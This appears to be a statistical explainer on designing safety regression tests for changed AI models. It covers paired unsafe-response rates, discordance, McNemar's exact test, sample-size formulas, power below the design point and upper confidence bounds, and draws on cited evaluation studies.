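# Worst-case guarantees and design-point power in safety regression tests of AI models

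## What a safety regression test compares, and the two claims it can support

A safety regression test checks whether a changed AI model (the candidate) is less safe than the model in use that it may replace (the baseline). The evaluation team sends the same prompts to both models, a scorer marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the team compares the two rates of unsafe responses. If the candidate does clearly worse, the team holds it back or repairs it. Otherwise the candidate passes, and the team has to say what the pass means.

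The term "regression test" comes from software engineering. To regress is to return to an earlier, usually worse, state. Mathur (2006), in *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing*, defines regression testing as a check that a modified program's new code works and that its unchanged code still works. Hartmann, in *30 Years of Regression Testing*, traces the term to papers at the first conference on software testing, in 1972. It is unrelated to statistical regression, which means fitting a line to data.

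A single failed test points to a bug in ordinary software, but not necessarily in a language model. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models on detecting toxic comments and found that 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong across updates. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, at least one answer still got worse. A team that treated every flip from right to wrong as a failure would reject most of these improvements. Ma and colleagues therefore argue for tracking rates over slices of the data and raising an alarm only when a rate crosses a threshold. A safety regression test applies that idea to the rate of unsafe responses.

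### Why a changed model needs a new test

Developers usually change a model after deploying it. They adapt it to new domains, patch it with corrected facts and give it new policies (*Where Did the Update Go?*, 2026), often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They compress models, for instance by storing the internal numbers at lower precision, to make them faster and cheaper to run. They may also leave the model unchanged and rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of test cases after any change of model version or prompt template, and after major changes to the documents the system draws on. Weakened refusals are among the failures the framework is meant to detect.

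A change can affect safety without being aimed at it. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned the language model BERT again, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy on four language tasks moved by less than one percentage point, but its answers to between 2.3% and 4.2% of the test items went from right to wrong. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in wording meant to get past a model's refusals. A second pretraining run on the same data changed which jailbreaks succeeded. The baseline's safety record is therefore weak evidence about a retrained candidate.

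### How the comparison runs

The team starts by listing its conditions. A condition is one setting in which it compares both models, such as a language, a harm category, a prompt format, a numerical precision or an agent scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). The team looks at conditions separately, though averaging over them would take less testing, because a change can do harm in one setting and good in another. In one of the GPT-3.5 updates that Ma and colleagues examined, accuracy fell by 9.6 points under the plainest prompt and rose under a prompt that included two worked examples. On the benchmark *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), non-English prompts lowered most models' safety scores a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. That benchmark compares models with one another rather than a model with its successor, but the uneven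 effect is a good reason not to test only in English.

The team should then fix the prompts before testing either model. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, describes a release suite of 11,167 cases, built from 3,867 base prompts and 7,300 attack variants and frozen in advance so that every model is tested on the same cases. The choice of prompts also determines what a violation rate means. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated from the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 outputs. A set of deliberately hard prompts would give a much higher violation rate for the same model, and both figures could be correct. Prompts can also be too easy. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says that its recent models score close to perfect on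 its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set no longer gives a useful signal of small changes.

Both models then answer. The team should rerun the baseline instead of reusing its old scores, because deployed models get updated too. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5 system card that figures for live models such as o3 may differ slightly from those published at launch. Even an unchanged model can give different answers on different hardware because rounding errors accumulate in the computation, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains.

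The last component is the scorer, which is usually another language model with written criteria. The developers in *Thomson* used an automated judge and did not calibrate its labels against human judgement. If a judge mislabels the candidate's new way of refusing, those errors bias the comparison, and adding more prompts will not correct it. In all the statistics that follow, an unsafe response is one that the scorer marks as unsafe.

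### Loss, and the error in measuring it

The *loss* is the candidate's unsafe-response rate minus the baseline's under one condition, in percentage points. A positive loss means that the candidate is worse. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a team tests 20 conditions with 248 prompts in each, and in one condition, say requests in Portuguese, it gets these counts:

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe |
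|---|---|---|
| **Baseline safe** | 218 | 15 |
| **Baseline unsafe** | 10 | 5 |

The baseline gave 15 unsafe responses (6.0%) and the candidate gave 20 (8.1%), a loss of 2.0 points. The two models received different scores on 25 prompts, about 10% of the total. This share is the *discordance rate*. Only those 25 prompts contribute to the loss, which is a net figure because 15 of them went from a safe response to an unsafe one and 10 went from unsafe to safe. The loss can therefore be zero even when many responses change. *Where Did the Update Go?* gives the example of a medical adaptation that rewrites a tenth of a model's legal answers and still passes any test based on outcomes, provided that the rewrites are no worse on average.

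The 2.0 points are the *observed loss*. The team wants to know the *true loss*, the difference it would find if it could test every prompt of the kind it sampled. The two differ by the *sampling error*, because another 248 prompts from the same source would give a somewhat different observed loss. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this error. Kübler and colleagues show that for two equally good models it is the square root of the discordance rate divided by the number of prompts. In the example, that is √(0.10 / 248) = 0.020, or 2 percentage points. About two thirds of repeated evaluations would land within 2 points of the true loss, and about 95% within 4.

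Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the standard error, which would be about 2.3 points with a separate set of 248 prompts for each. The reduction is modest because unsafe responses are rare in this example. For accuracy tests on which models score around 50%, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, and ten rewordings of one request give the team less information than ten separate requests.

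Most regression tests are *detection tests*. They assume no loss and flag the candidate only if the data contradict that assumption. The *significance level* is the probability of flagging a candidate whose true loss is zero. Evaluators usually set it at 5%, which Kübler and colleagues note is a convention with no deeper meaning. In the example, a 5% level sets the threshold for flagging at 1.645 standard errors above zero, or 3.3 points. The observed loss of 2.0 points is below that, so the candidate passes.

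*Power* is the probability that the test flags a loss of a given true size. If the true loss were 5 points, observed losses would scatter around 5 with a standard error of 2, and about 80% of them would exceed the alarm line at 3.3. The team chose 248 prompts to get this 80% power. The 5-point loss is the test's *design point*, the size of loss the team planned to detect with a stated probability. Power varies with the true loss, so "80% power" is incomplete without the size of the loss.

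The *upper confidence bound* indicates how large the true loss might still be. The team computes it from the data using a method that puts the bound above the true loss in at least a stated share of repeated evaluations, here 95%. A simple version adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed loss: 2.0 + 3.3 = 5.3 points.

### Two claims

After a pass, the team might want to say either of two things:

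- "We would probably have noticed a loss of 5 points."
- "The loss is below 5 points in every condition tested."

The two claims are easy to confuse, but in the Portuguese condition only one of them holds for a loss of 5 points. The test had 80% power to detect a 5-point loss, so the team can say that it would probably have noticed a loss of that size. But the upper confidence bound on the loss is 5.3 points, so the team cannot say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the loss is below 5 points.

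The claim about noticing, or *detection claim*, describes a procedure. It follows from the number of prompts, the expected discordance rate and the significance level, so the team could have written it down before sending any prompts. It is the same whether the observed loss is 0 points or 3 points, both of which count as passes. It also concerns only one size of loss, the design point.

The *bounding claim* is that the candidate's loss is below 5 points. It rules out every loss of 5 points or more, in all 20 conditions at once, and the team can make it only if the data support it. Evaluators support it with a non-inferiority test, in which they presume that the loss is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, draw the same distinction between failing to detect harm and certifying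 that any harm stays within a tolerance.

They also caution that, although the bounding claim is about the model, its 95% confidence level describes the method. Bounds computed this way hold in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular candidate is within the tolerance. To calculate that probability, a team would also have to say how likely it thought losses of various sizes were before the test.

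### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who ask for a worst-case guarantee may want protection against different things, and a sample of prompts can provide only some of that protection.

They may mean the worst case over possible true losses. Such a guarantee holds whatever the true loss in the Portuguese condition is, which nobody knows. The upper confidence bound meets this standard because its 95% applies equally to a true loss of 0, 3 or 12 points. The 80% power figure does not, because it holds for a true loss of 5 points but not for smaller ones. Sampling works well for this kind of worst case, and more prompts give a tighter bound.

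Or they may mean the worst case over the listed conditions, which is the largest true loss among the 20. Sampling can address this too, provided that the team draws prompts in each condition and accounts for estimating 20 losses instead of one. The guarantee covers only the listed conditions, so a team that left Swahili off its list has learned nothing about Swahili. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that their certificates cover the specified scores, slices and evaluation distributions, and exclude undiscovered slices and later shifts in use.

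The most demanding reading is the worst case over all inputs that an adversary might try. Sampling can't establish this, because an adversary does not draw prompts at random. Even if all 248 responses in a condition were safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the unsafe-response rate would be about 1.2%, or roughly one prompt in eighty, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one unsafe response. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 refused a benchmark prompt on discriminatory language and offered to help address such language instead. Given a variation of the prompt, it produced a list of offensive terms for Asian Americans in all five runs. A fixed test set containing only the original prompt would have recorded a safe response.

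A team can use sampling to test part of what an adversary might do if it fixes an attack method in advance and lists it as a condition, as with the 7,300 attack variants in *Thomson*. The test then measures how often those attacks succeed against each model, and a bound on the difference is meaningful. That bound does not cover an attacker who studies the candidate and adapts. In the models that Chang and colleagues trained, the most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was still the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, so attacks selected for their success against the baseline may well miss the candidate's weakest points. Finding those points takes a search, by people or by automated attackers, and an unsuccessful search shows only that the methods used found nothing within the budget.

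## Choosing a regression size and the number of prompts needed to detect it

The Portuguese test in the running example used 248 prompts. That number follows from four others: the loss the team wants to detect, the false-alarm rate it will accept, the power it wants, and the discordance rate it expects. The team chooses the first three, but it has to estimate the discordance rate, which depends on the two models, before it can plan the test.

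### The design point

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises evaluators to aim to detect the smallest difference that would change their decision, and to write it down before they see any results. Otherwise they may adjust their idea of an important difference to fit the one they observe. In a safety test, the decision is whether to release the candidate, so the team has to choose the smallest increase in harm that would stop the release.

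To convert percentage points into harm, the team needs an estimate of traffic. Suppose users send 10,000 requests a month like the Portuguese test prompts. At the baseline rate of 6%, 600 responses would be unsafe, and a loss of 5 points would add 500 more. This conversion fails if the test prompts are much harder than real traffic. The team might accept 500 more unsafe responses a month if the typical one is a crude joke, but if it is a usable recipe for a poison, even a loss of half a point is too much. Different harm categories should therefore have different design points. The running example uses 5 points everywhere only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

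### The false-alarm rate and the power

With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a team will wrongly flag one harmless candidate in 20 and miss one in five candidates whose loss is exactly at the design point. This treats a false alarm as the worse mistake, which is a strange default for a safety test, since a false alarm takes some days to investigate while a missed loss reaches users. Raising the power to 90% would take 343 prompts per condition instead of 248, and many teams should probably do it.

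The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each condition separately, so with 20 conditions, a candidate that is no worse on any of them will still set off one false alarm on average. Lowering the rate to 1% per condition would take 402 prompts at 80% power.

The test in the example is one-sided, so it flags the candidate only for being worse. A two-sided test, which also flags improvements, would need 314 prompts for the same power. Kübler and colleagues choose the one-sided test because it is more sensitive to regressions, the only changes it is meant to catch.

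### The discordance rate

To estimate the discordance rate, the team runs a pilot in which it sends a small set of prompts to both models and counts how many receive different scores. If 10 out of 100 do, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 18%. Jarmak recommends adding a margin because of this uncertainty. If the team plans for 10% and the real rate is 15%, its 248 prompts give 65% power to detect a 5-point loss instead of the planned 80%. During the pilot, the team should count the differences without checking which model did better, because checking would give it an early look at the result.

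Figures from other evaluations can serve as a rough check. Kübler and colleagues measured how often items "flip", or change score, when the language model Llama-3.1 8B Instruct is altered. Between 4% and 13% of items flipped in compressed versions, and 21% flipped in a pruned version of the related base model, with many of its internal connections removed. The models scored between 30% and 43% on these tests of ability, which left plenty of room for items to flip in both directions. There is less room on safety prompts that both models usually handle well, because the discordance rate can't exceed the sum of their unsafe-response rates.

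The discordance rate, the share of prompts on which the two models' scores differ, can't be smaller than the loss. If a pilot on two equally safe models finds 2% discordance, the team can't use 2% in a calculation for a 5-point loss, since a loss of that size would make at least 5% of the scores differ. The team needs the rate it would see if the candidate were worse by the design point. In the running example this rate is 10%, because 7.5% of prompts go from safe to unsafe and 2.5% go the other way, for a net loss of 5 points.

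### The number of prompts

The derivation of the sample-size formula starts with a score for each prompt, which is +1 if only the candidate's response is unsafe, −1 if only the baseline's is, and 0 if both responses are safe or both are unsafe. The observed loss is the average score over n prompts.

Kübler and colleagues show that the variance of a single score is d − L², where d is the discordance rate and L is the true loss. When there is no loss, the variance is d, which gives the familiar standard error of √(d / n) for the mean of n scores.

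The threshold for flagging lies z₁ standard errors above zero. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, z₁ = 1.645, the point on a bell curve that random error exceeds 5% of the time. For 80% of observed losses to land above the threshold, the true loss L must lie a further z₂ = 0.842 standard errors beyond it. So the design point has to satisfy

L = (z₁ + z₂) × √(d / n),

and solving for n gives

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / L².**

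With the running example's numbers, (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.18, and 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 247.3, which rounds up to 248 prompts. For a design point of 2 points the answer is 1,546. Because the design point enters as a square, halving it quadruples the test. The discordance rate enters in simple proportion:

| Design point | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 124 | 248 | 371 |
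| 2 points | 773 | 1,546 | 2,319 |
| 1 point | 3,092 | 6,183 | 9,274 |

With a design point of 5 points, a test over 20 conditions needs 4,960 prompts in total, or 9,920 responses from the two models together. With a design point of 2 points, it needs 61,840 responses. Either number may be affordable for short text answers but not for agents. In *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression-testing AI agents, Bhardwaj (2026) estimates that a complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so one check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

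A team with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect. With 100 prompts per condition and 10% discordance, this is 2.487 × √(0.10 / 100), or 7.9 points, at 80% power. If a smaller loss would change the decision, Jarmak advises narrowing the claim or withholding the verdict before spending the money. Calculating power afterwards from the observed loss doesn't help, because a smaller observed loss always gives a lower figure.

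The derivation uses a *normal approximation*, which treats the observed loss as if it followed a bell curve. It also uses the no-loss variance d throughout, although d − L² would be more accurate once there is a loss. Using d makes little difference here, since the more accurate variance gives 246 prompts instead of 248. The normal approximation matters more, because only about 25 of the 248 prompts will be discordant.

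### McNemar's exact test

In 1947, Quinn McNemar described a test for comparing two proportions measured on the same subjects. He showed that only the subjects whose two outcomes differ help to decide whether the proportions differ. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version. If the two models are equally safe, each discordant prompt is equally likely to have got worse or better, so the number that got worse should follow the same distribution as the number of heads in a run of fair coin tosses, with one toss per discordant prompt. The test calculates the probability of getting at least as many heads as there were prompts that got worse.

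In the Portuguese condition, 15 of the 25 discordant prompts went from safe to unsafe. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 25 tosses 21% of the time, so the test does not flag the candidate. The test would flag it if at least 18 of the 25 went from safe to unsafe, an observed loss of 4.4 points. The normal approximation gave a threshold of 3.3 points.

The exact test's real false-alarm rate can fall below the 5% limit because counts are whole numbers. In 25 fair coin flips, the chance of 17 or more heads is 5.4%, just over the limit, and the chance of 18 or more is 2.2%. With 25 discordant prompts, the test therefore flags a regression only when at least 18 get worse, and its real false-alarm rate is 2.2%. This keeps false alarms within the 5% limit but reduces power. With 248 prompts and a true loss of 5 points, power is about 77%, and a few dozen more prompts would bring it back to 80%.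 When there are very few discordant prompts, the exact test can't flag anything. Even if four out of four get worse, a fair coin would give the same result 1 time in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the limit.

### What a very large suite can detect

Kübler and colleagues ran their tests on a suite of six ability benchmarks with 25,282 items. They began with changes that in theory should make no difference to the 8B Llama model: running it a second time, serving it with different software, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and switching to an older type of processor. These changes still flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the items, about equally in both directions, and the tests flagged none of the four variants.

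Two of the compressed variants show why the direction of the flips matters, since an alarm threshold on the flip rate could hardly separate them. One flipped 8.7% of items and lost no accuracy. The other, which stored the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. Equally good models would produce a drop that large by chance about once in 60,000 tests.

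The smallest drop that the paper highlights is 0.29 points, from the same change to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This comparison used 20,282 items because the researchers left out a mathematics benchmark on which a parsing mismatch had given the unmodified model a score close to zero. The evidence is weaker than for the 8B model. The test on the pooled items gave a p-value of 2.5%, and the paper's rule flags a model when any one of three tests gives a p-value below 5%, including one that checks for a drop confined to a single benchmark. The rule's false-alarm rate could therefore reach 15% in theory, although the researchers found a lower rate in simulations.

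That suite had not been sized for a 0.29-point drop either. With the 4.2% flip rate in that comparison, the formula gives about 65% power for a true drop of 0.29 points, so the test would miss a drop of that size about 35% of the time, even though it detected a loss here. Power reaches 80% only when the true drop is at least about 0.36 points.

Kübler and colleagues explain that no table can give the number of items needed to detect a drop of a given size for all models, because that number depends on the flip rate. The formula gives about 113,000 items for detecting a 0.2-point drop with 95% probability at the 4.2% flip rate of the 70B comparison, and about 244,000 at the 9.0% rate of the 8B comparison. More flips mean more random changes in both directions, which make a given net loss harder to see. Readers therefore cannot work out a test's power from a report that gives the number of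 prompts and the design point but not the flip rate.

By the same reasoning, prompts on which the two models always agree only add cost, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to flip. They ran their baseline model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Removing these still left 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a heavily compressed version of the model produced.

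Trimming is riskier for safety tests than it looks, because the missing 356 flips, about 14%, were on questions that the baseline had answered consistently. In a safety test, such flips would include prompts that the baseline reliably refuses and the candidate does not, which are the failures a team most wants to find. Trimming also changes the scale. If a team discards half its prompts and keeps all the flips, a 5-point loss becomes a 10-point loss, and the team has to adjust the design point to match.

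### Related prompts and repeated samples

Many safety sets violate the formula's assumption that prompts are independent, because they contain families of related prompts, such as one jailbreak template filled with 25 different topics. If the candidate is vulnerable to one prompt in a family, it is probably vulnerable to the others too.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction, the *design effect* 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the Portuguese test would need 471 prompts to match the precision of 248 independent ones. If the team kept to 248 and ignored the correlation, the true standard error would be 2.8 points instead of 2.0, and the false-alarm rate would be about 12% instead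 of the nominal 5%. In a paired test, ρ is the correlation between the differences in score. It may be lower than the correlation between the responses themselves, because some of what family members share affects both models equally. A pilot that includes several whole families can give a rough estimate of ρ.

Repeated runs of the same prompt form the most closely related family. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether six models with access to tools would attempt forbidden actions. For each model and setting, they ran 84 combinations of scenario and wording three times and analysed the results as 252 observations. They acknowledge that this makes their standard errors too small. When they kept only one run of each combination as a check, 13 of the 16 differences between system prompts that had been significant after correction remained so, but those differences were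 large.

Pooling the runs matters more for the paper's null result. Blocking forbidden tool calls did not measurably reduce the models' attempts to make them, and the paper gives a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points for that comparison. This figure treats the 252 runs as independent. If the three runs of each combination always agreed, it would be 17 to 23 points. The actual figure is somewhere between these two cases.

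Sampling each prompt several times can reduce the number of prompts needed. Paired results vary both because some prompts are harder for the candidate than others and because each response is partly luck. More samples per prompt average out only the luck. Suppose the two sources contribute equally to the 10% in the running example. With five samples per prompt from each model, the team would need 149 prompts instead of 248, but 745 responses from each model instead of 248. Using new prompts takes fewer responses, so it is the better choice unless good prompts are scarce, as they often are for specialised harms. If the team takes five samples per prompt, it should average the results for each prompt before comparing the models. The averages are no longer simply safe or unsafe, so McNemar's test doesn't apply. Kübler and colleagues offer a version for such scores that repeatedly shuffles the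 two models' labels.

Teams also need to keep track of whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card gives the share of prompts that produced a problem but not the share of responses, which are what users receive.

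The number of samples worth taking also depends on what the team wants to generalise to. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) distinguishes two targets. If the team cares only about these 248 prompts, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same ones, so differences between prompts add no error. If the prompts represent all requests of their kind, those differences contribute fully to the error. With the even split assumed above and five samples per prompt, the standard error would be 0.6 points for the fixed set and 1.6 points for the wider population. Ye cites work on code evaluation in which the usual interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the first target and about half as wide as it should have been for the second.

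Most safety claims are about the wider population of prompts. A fixed set makes sense if the prompts are themselves the standard, for example a list of requests the model must refuse by contract. Otherwise, a team that resamples the same 248 prompts hundreds of times will get a very precise result for those prompts, but will probably be asked about the wider population.

### Rare harms

A design point of 5 percentage points has little meaning for a harm that occurs in 1% of responses, since a regression that large would raise the rate sixfold. The regressions that matter here are fractions of a point, and the number of prompts needed to detect them grows quickly as they get smaller.

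Kaur calculated the power of eight well-known safety suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the part of SafetyBench that the audit considered, with 2,100 questions. It was 18.7% for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests. Reaching 80% power would require about 3,679 prompts for each model. The same calculation applies to a model whose harm rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, although Kaur framed the audit around improvements.

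These percentages follow from the suites' sizes and the harm rates Kaur assumed, and are not findings about any model. Kaur applied the same rates to all eight suites even though they measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Other assumptions would change the exact percentages, but under most of them a few hundred prompts still couldn't reveal a half-point change.

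The calculation also assumes two separate sets of prompts. Pairing, which means running both models on the same prompts, might reduce the number needed a great deal or not at all. If the models never fail on the same prompt, the discordance rate is 1.5% and the paired formula gives about 3,700 prompts, no fewer than with separate sets. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails, the discordance rate falls to 0.5% and the number drops to about 1,240. That figure is optimistic because the test would rely on about six discordant prompts, too few for the bell curve to describe well.

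A more dependable remedy is to use prompts on which models fail more often. Detecting a halving from 8% to 4% takes about 430 prompts per model, and in Kaur's audit half of the suites had enough power at that rate. The resulting loss applies to the harder prompts, and the team needs a separate argument for what it implies about ordinary use. Bounding a single model's harm rate requires different sample sizes, and Kaur notes that a suite can be large enough for that but too small to compare two models.

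### Checking the decision rule

The formula gives the power only for a rule that flags the candidate whenever the loss is statistically significant. Many teams add further conditions, which change the power. The safest way to check the power of the complete rule is by simulation. The team generates several thousand sets of paired scores with a true loss equal to the design point, applies the rule to each set, and counts how often it flags the candidate.

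AgentAssay shows what such a check can catch. Bhardwaj's rule declares a regression only if the observed drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as the design point. The second requirement has the sensible purpose of not blocking a release over a drop that is real but too small to matter, since a large enough test will find such drops.

Observed losses scatter on both sides of the true loss. If the true loss is exactly 5 points, about half of all evaluations will observe a loss below 5 and fail the second requirement. Power at the design point is therefore about 50%, however many prompts the team uses. With the running example's 248 prompts, the true loss must be 6.7 points for the rule to flag it 80% of the time.

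The paper nevertheless includes a theorem that its rule detects a drop of exactly the design-point size with at least the planned power, but the proof does not support it. The proof shows that the significance test alone has the planned power and that the second requirement holds at least half the time. These facts don't imply that the whole rule has the planned power, because two requirements can't both hold more often than the less likely one does. The proof relies on an inequality that multiplies the two probabilities, which guarantees only 40% power when the planned power is 80%. The actual power is about 50%, because both requirements depend on the same observed drop and an evaluation that meets the stricter one almost always meets the other.

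The harm from this depends on how a team treats AgentAssay's third verdict, "inconclusive", which applies when the drop is significant but smaller than the design point. In the running example, with a true loss of 5 points, the rule would declare a regression in about 50% of evaluations, an inconclusive result in 30% and a pass in 20%. A team keeps its 80% protection if it holds back inconclusive candidates, but if it releases them, it misses half of the losses it designed the test to catch.

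The fix is to set the minimum observed drop below the design point, by at least 0.842 standard errors for 80% power. With 248 prompts, the minimum can be at most 3.3 points, which is already the significance threshold, so the extra requirement has no effect. With 1,546 prompts, the standard error is 0.8 points and the minimum can be as high as 4.3 points. At 4.3 points, the rule ignores most losses of 2 or 3 points, as intended, and still flags a 5-point loss 80% of the time.

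## What a passed detection test says about smaller losses

The team in the running example planned its test around a loss of 5 points. A changed model could just as easily be worse by 1 or 2 points, and the team can use the numbers it already has to calculate how often the test would detect a loss that small.

### Power below the design point

The 248-prompt test has a standard error of 2.0 points and flags the candidate when the observed loss exceeds 3.3 points. If the true loss is 2.5 points, the threshold lies 0.8 points above it, or 0.40 standard errors, and 34% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance. For a true loss of 1.25 points the distance is 1.02 standard errors, which leaves about 15%. In general,

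**power = Φ(L / SE − 1.645),**

where L is the true loss, SE is the standard error and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The table applies this to the 248-prompt test and to the test of 1,546 prompts that the team would need for a design point of 2 points. Both columns assume that the discordance rate stays at 10%.

| True loss | Flagged, 248 prompts | Flagged, 1,546 prompts |
|---|---|---|
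| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 points | 8% | 15% |
| 1.25 points | 15% | 46% |
| 2.5 points | 34% | 93% |
| 3.3 points | 50% | 99% |
| 5 points | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 7.5 points | 98% | over 99.9% |

Adding prompts compresses the power curve towards zero loss without changing its shape. The larger test has 80% power at a loss of 2 points, 34% at 1 point and 15% at half a point. Any test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power at its design point will detect a loss half as large as the design point only about a third of the time.

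At a loss of zero, both tests flag 5% of candidates. The flag rate changes continuously with the loss, so the probability of missing a positive loss approaches 95% as the loss shrinks toward zero. That limit is the worst case over all positive losses, whatever the sample size. A suite of 618,000 prompts would detect a loss of a tenth of a point 80% of the time but miss a loss of a thousandth of a point about 95% of the time. McNemar's exact test does slightly worse because its actual false-alarm rate is below 5%.

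A better test would not solve this problem. Two models that differ by a thousandth of a point produce nearly the same data as two models that don't differ at all, so a test that flagged most of the tiny losses would also flag most of the harmless candidates. Raising the false-alarm rate to 20% would lower the worst-case miss probability only to 80%, and few teams would accept that many false alarms for so small an improvement.

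Explanations of power often leave out the size of the effect. The tutorial *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* introduces the usual 20% miss rate as the chance of failing to reject the null hypothesis (here, no loss) whenever it is false. But the 20% applies only to the effect size the study was planned for. At half that size, the miss rate is 66%. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list 25 common misreadings of statistical results, including the belief that a non-significant result means a small effect. They point out that in a small study, noise can hide even a large effect.

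The planned power is a minimum for losses above the design point. Power increases with the size of the loss, so the test misses any loss of 5 points or more at most 20% of the time.

### The upper bound after a pass

The test passes every candidate whose observed loss is 3.3 points or less. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true loss is 3.3 points above the observed loss, so passing candidates can have very different bounds. The bound is 3.3 points for a candidate with an observed loss of zero and about 6.6 for one that barely passes. For the Portuguese result, an observed loss of 2.0 points, it is 5.3.

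All three tests had a planned power of 80% at a 5-point loss, but only the candidate with an observed loss of zero has a bound below 5 points. The team can exclude a 5-point loss with 95% confidence only if it observes a loss below 1.7 points, and readers can't tell from a pass alone whether the observed loss was that small.

Planned power does imply a weak bound on the true loss. A candidate whose true loss is 5 points or more passes at most 20% of the time, so a team that claims after every pass that the loss is below 5 points will be wrong in at most 20% of repeated evaluations. This is equivalent to an 80% confidence bound. For a result that barely passes, that bound is 0.842 standard errors above the observed loss, or 5.0 points. For every pass to exclude a 5-point loss at 95% confidence, the test would need 95% power at 5 points, which takes 433 prompts. A non-inferiority test is a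 more direct way to rule out such a loss.

A bare pass rules out even less when the estimate is noisier. With 62 prompts instead of 248, the standard error doubles, the threshold rises to 6.6 points, and a candidate that barely passes has an upper bound of 13.2 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate an extreme case in which the true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. A rule that blocks a release only when the loss significantly exceeds the tolerance would pass such a candidate 56% of the time.

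### Why 80% power does not make a team 80% sure

A test with 80% power to detect a 5-point loss has an 80% chance of flagging the candidate if the loss is 5 points. After a pass, the team wants a different probability, that of a 5-point loss given that the candidate passed. Power alone doesn't provide this, so the team can't conclude from a pass that they can be 80% sure there is no 5-point loss. Greenland and colleagues observe that many scientists confuse probabilities in this way despite considerable training.

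Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, but it needs a *prior*, an estimate of how likely the loss was before the test. If one candidate in five has a 5-point loss in this condition and the rest have none, then 200 of every 1,000 candidates have the loss. The test passes 40 of them, along with 760 of the 800 without it. Of the 800 candidates that pass, 40 have the loss, or 5%, so the team can be 95% sure that a candidate that passes does not have it. That figure would be 80% only if the prior were about 54%.

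Now suppose that each worse candidate has a loss of 2.5 points. The test passes 131 of the 200 worse candidates, which make up about 15% of all passes. Their share was 20% before the test, so the team learns very little from a pass.

Kaur expresses the strength of such evidence as a *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds. For a pass in the running example, the factor is 0.21 for a 5-point loss against none, 0.69 for 2.5 points and 0.89 for 1.25 points. A factor of 1 would be no evidence. Kaur finds the same weakening with rare harms. If a benchmark of 520 prompts turns up no harmful response, that result multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 0.07. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, because a clean result was likely either way.

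Reporting only that a candidate passed also leaves out the size of the observed loss. With the 20% prior on a 5-point loss, an observed loss of zero lowers the probability of that loss to about 1%, and the Portuguese result lowers it to about 12%. An observed loss of 3.3 points, which barely passes, raises the probability to about 40% because 3.3 is closer to 5 than to zero.

A prior with only two possible losses is artificial. A realistic prior would include improvements and losses of many sizes, and passing the test would do least to rule out the small losses.

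### Power computed from the observed loss

Some analysts recalculate power after a non-significant result, using the observed effect instead of the planned one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this *observed power*. They show that it adds no information to the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect, because each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power.

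In the running example, observed power is 26% for the Portuguese result, 5% for an observed loss of zero, and 50% for a result that barely passes. In a one-sided test like this one, observed power after a pass can never exceed 50%. Analysts therefore can never use it to argue, as they want to, that power was high and the test still found nothing.

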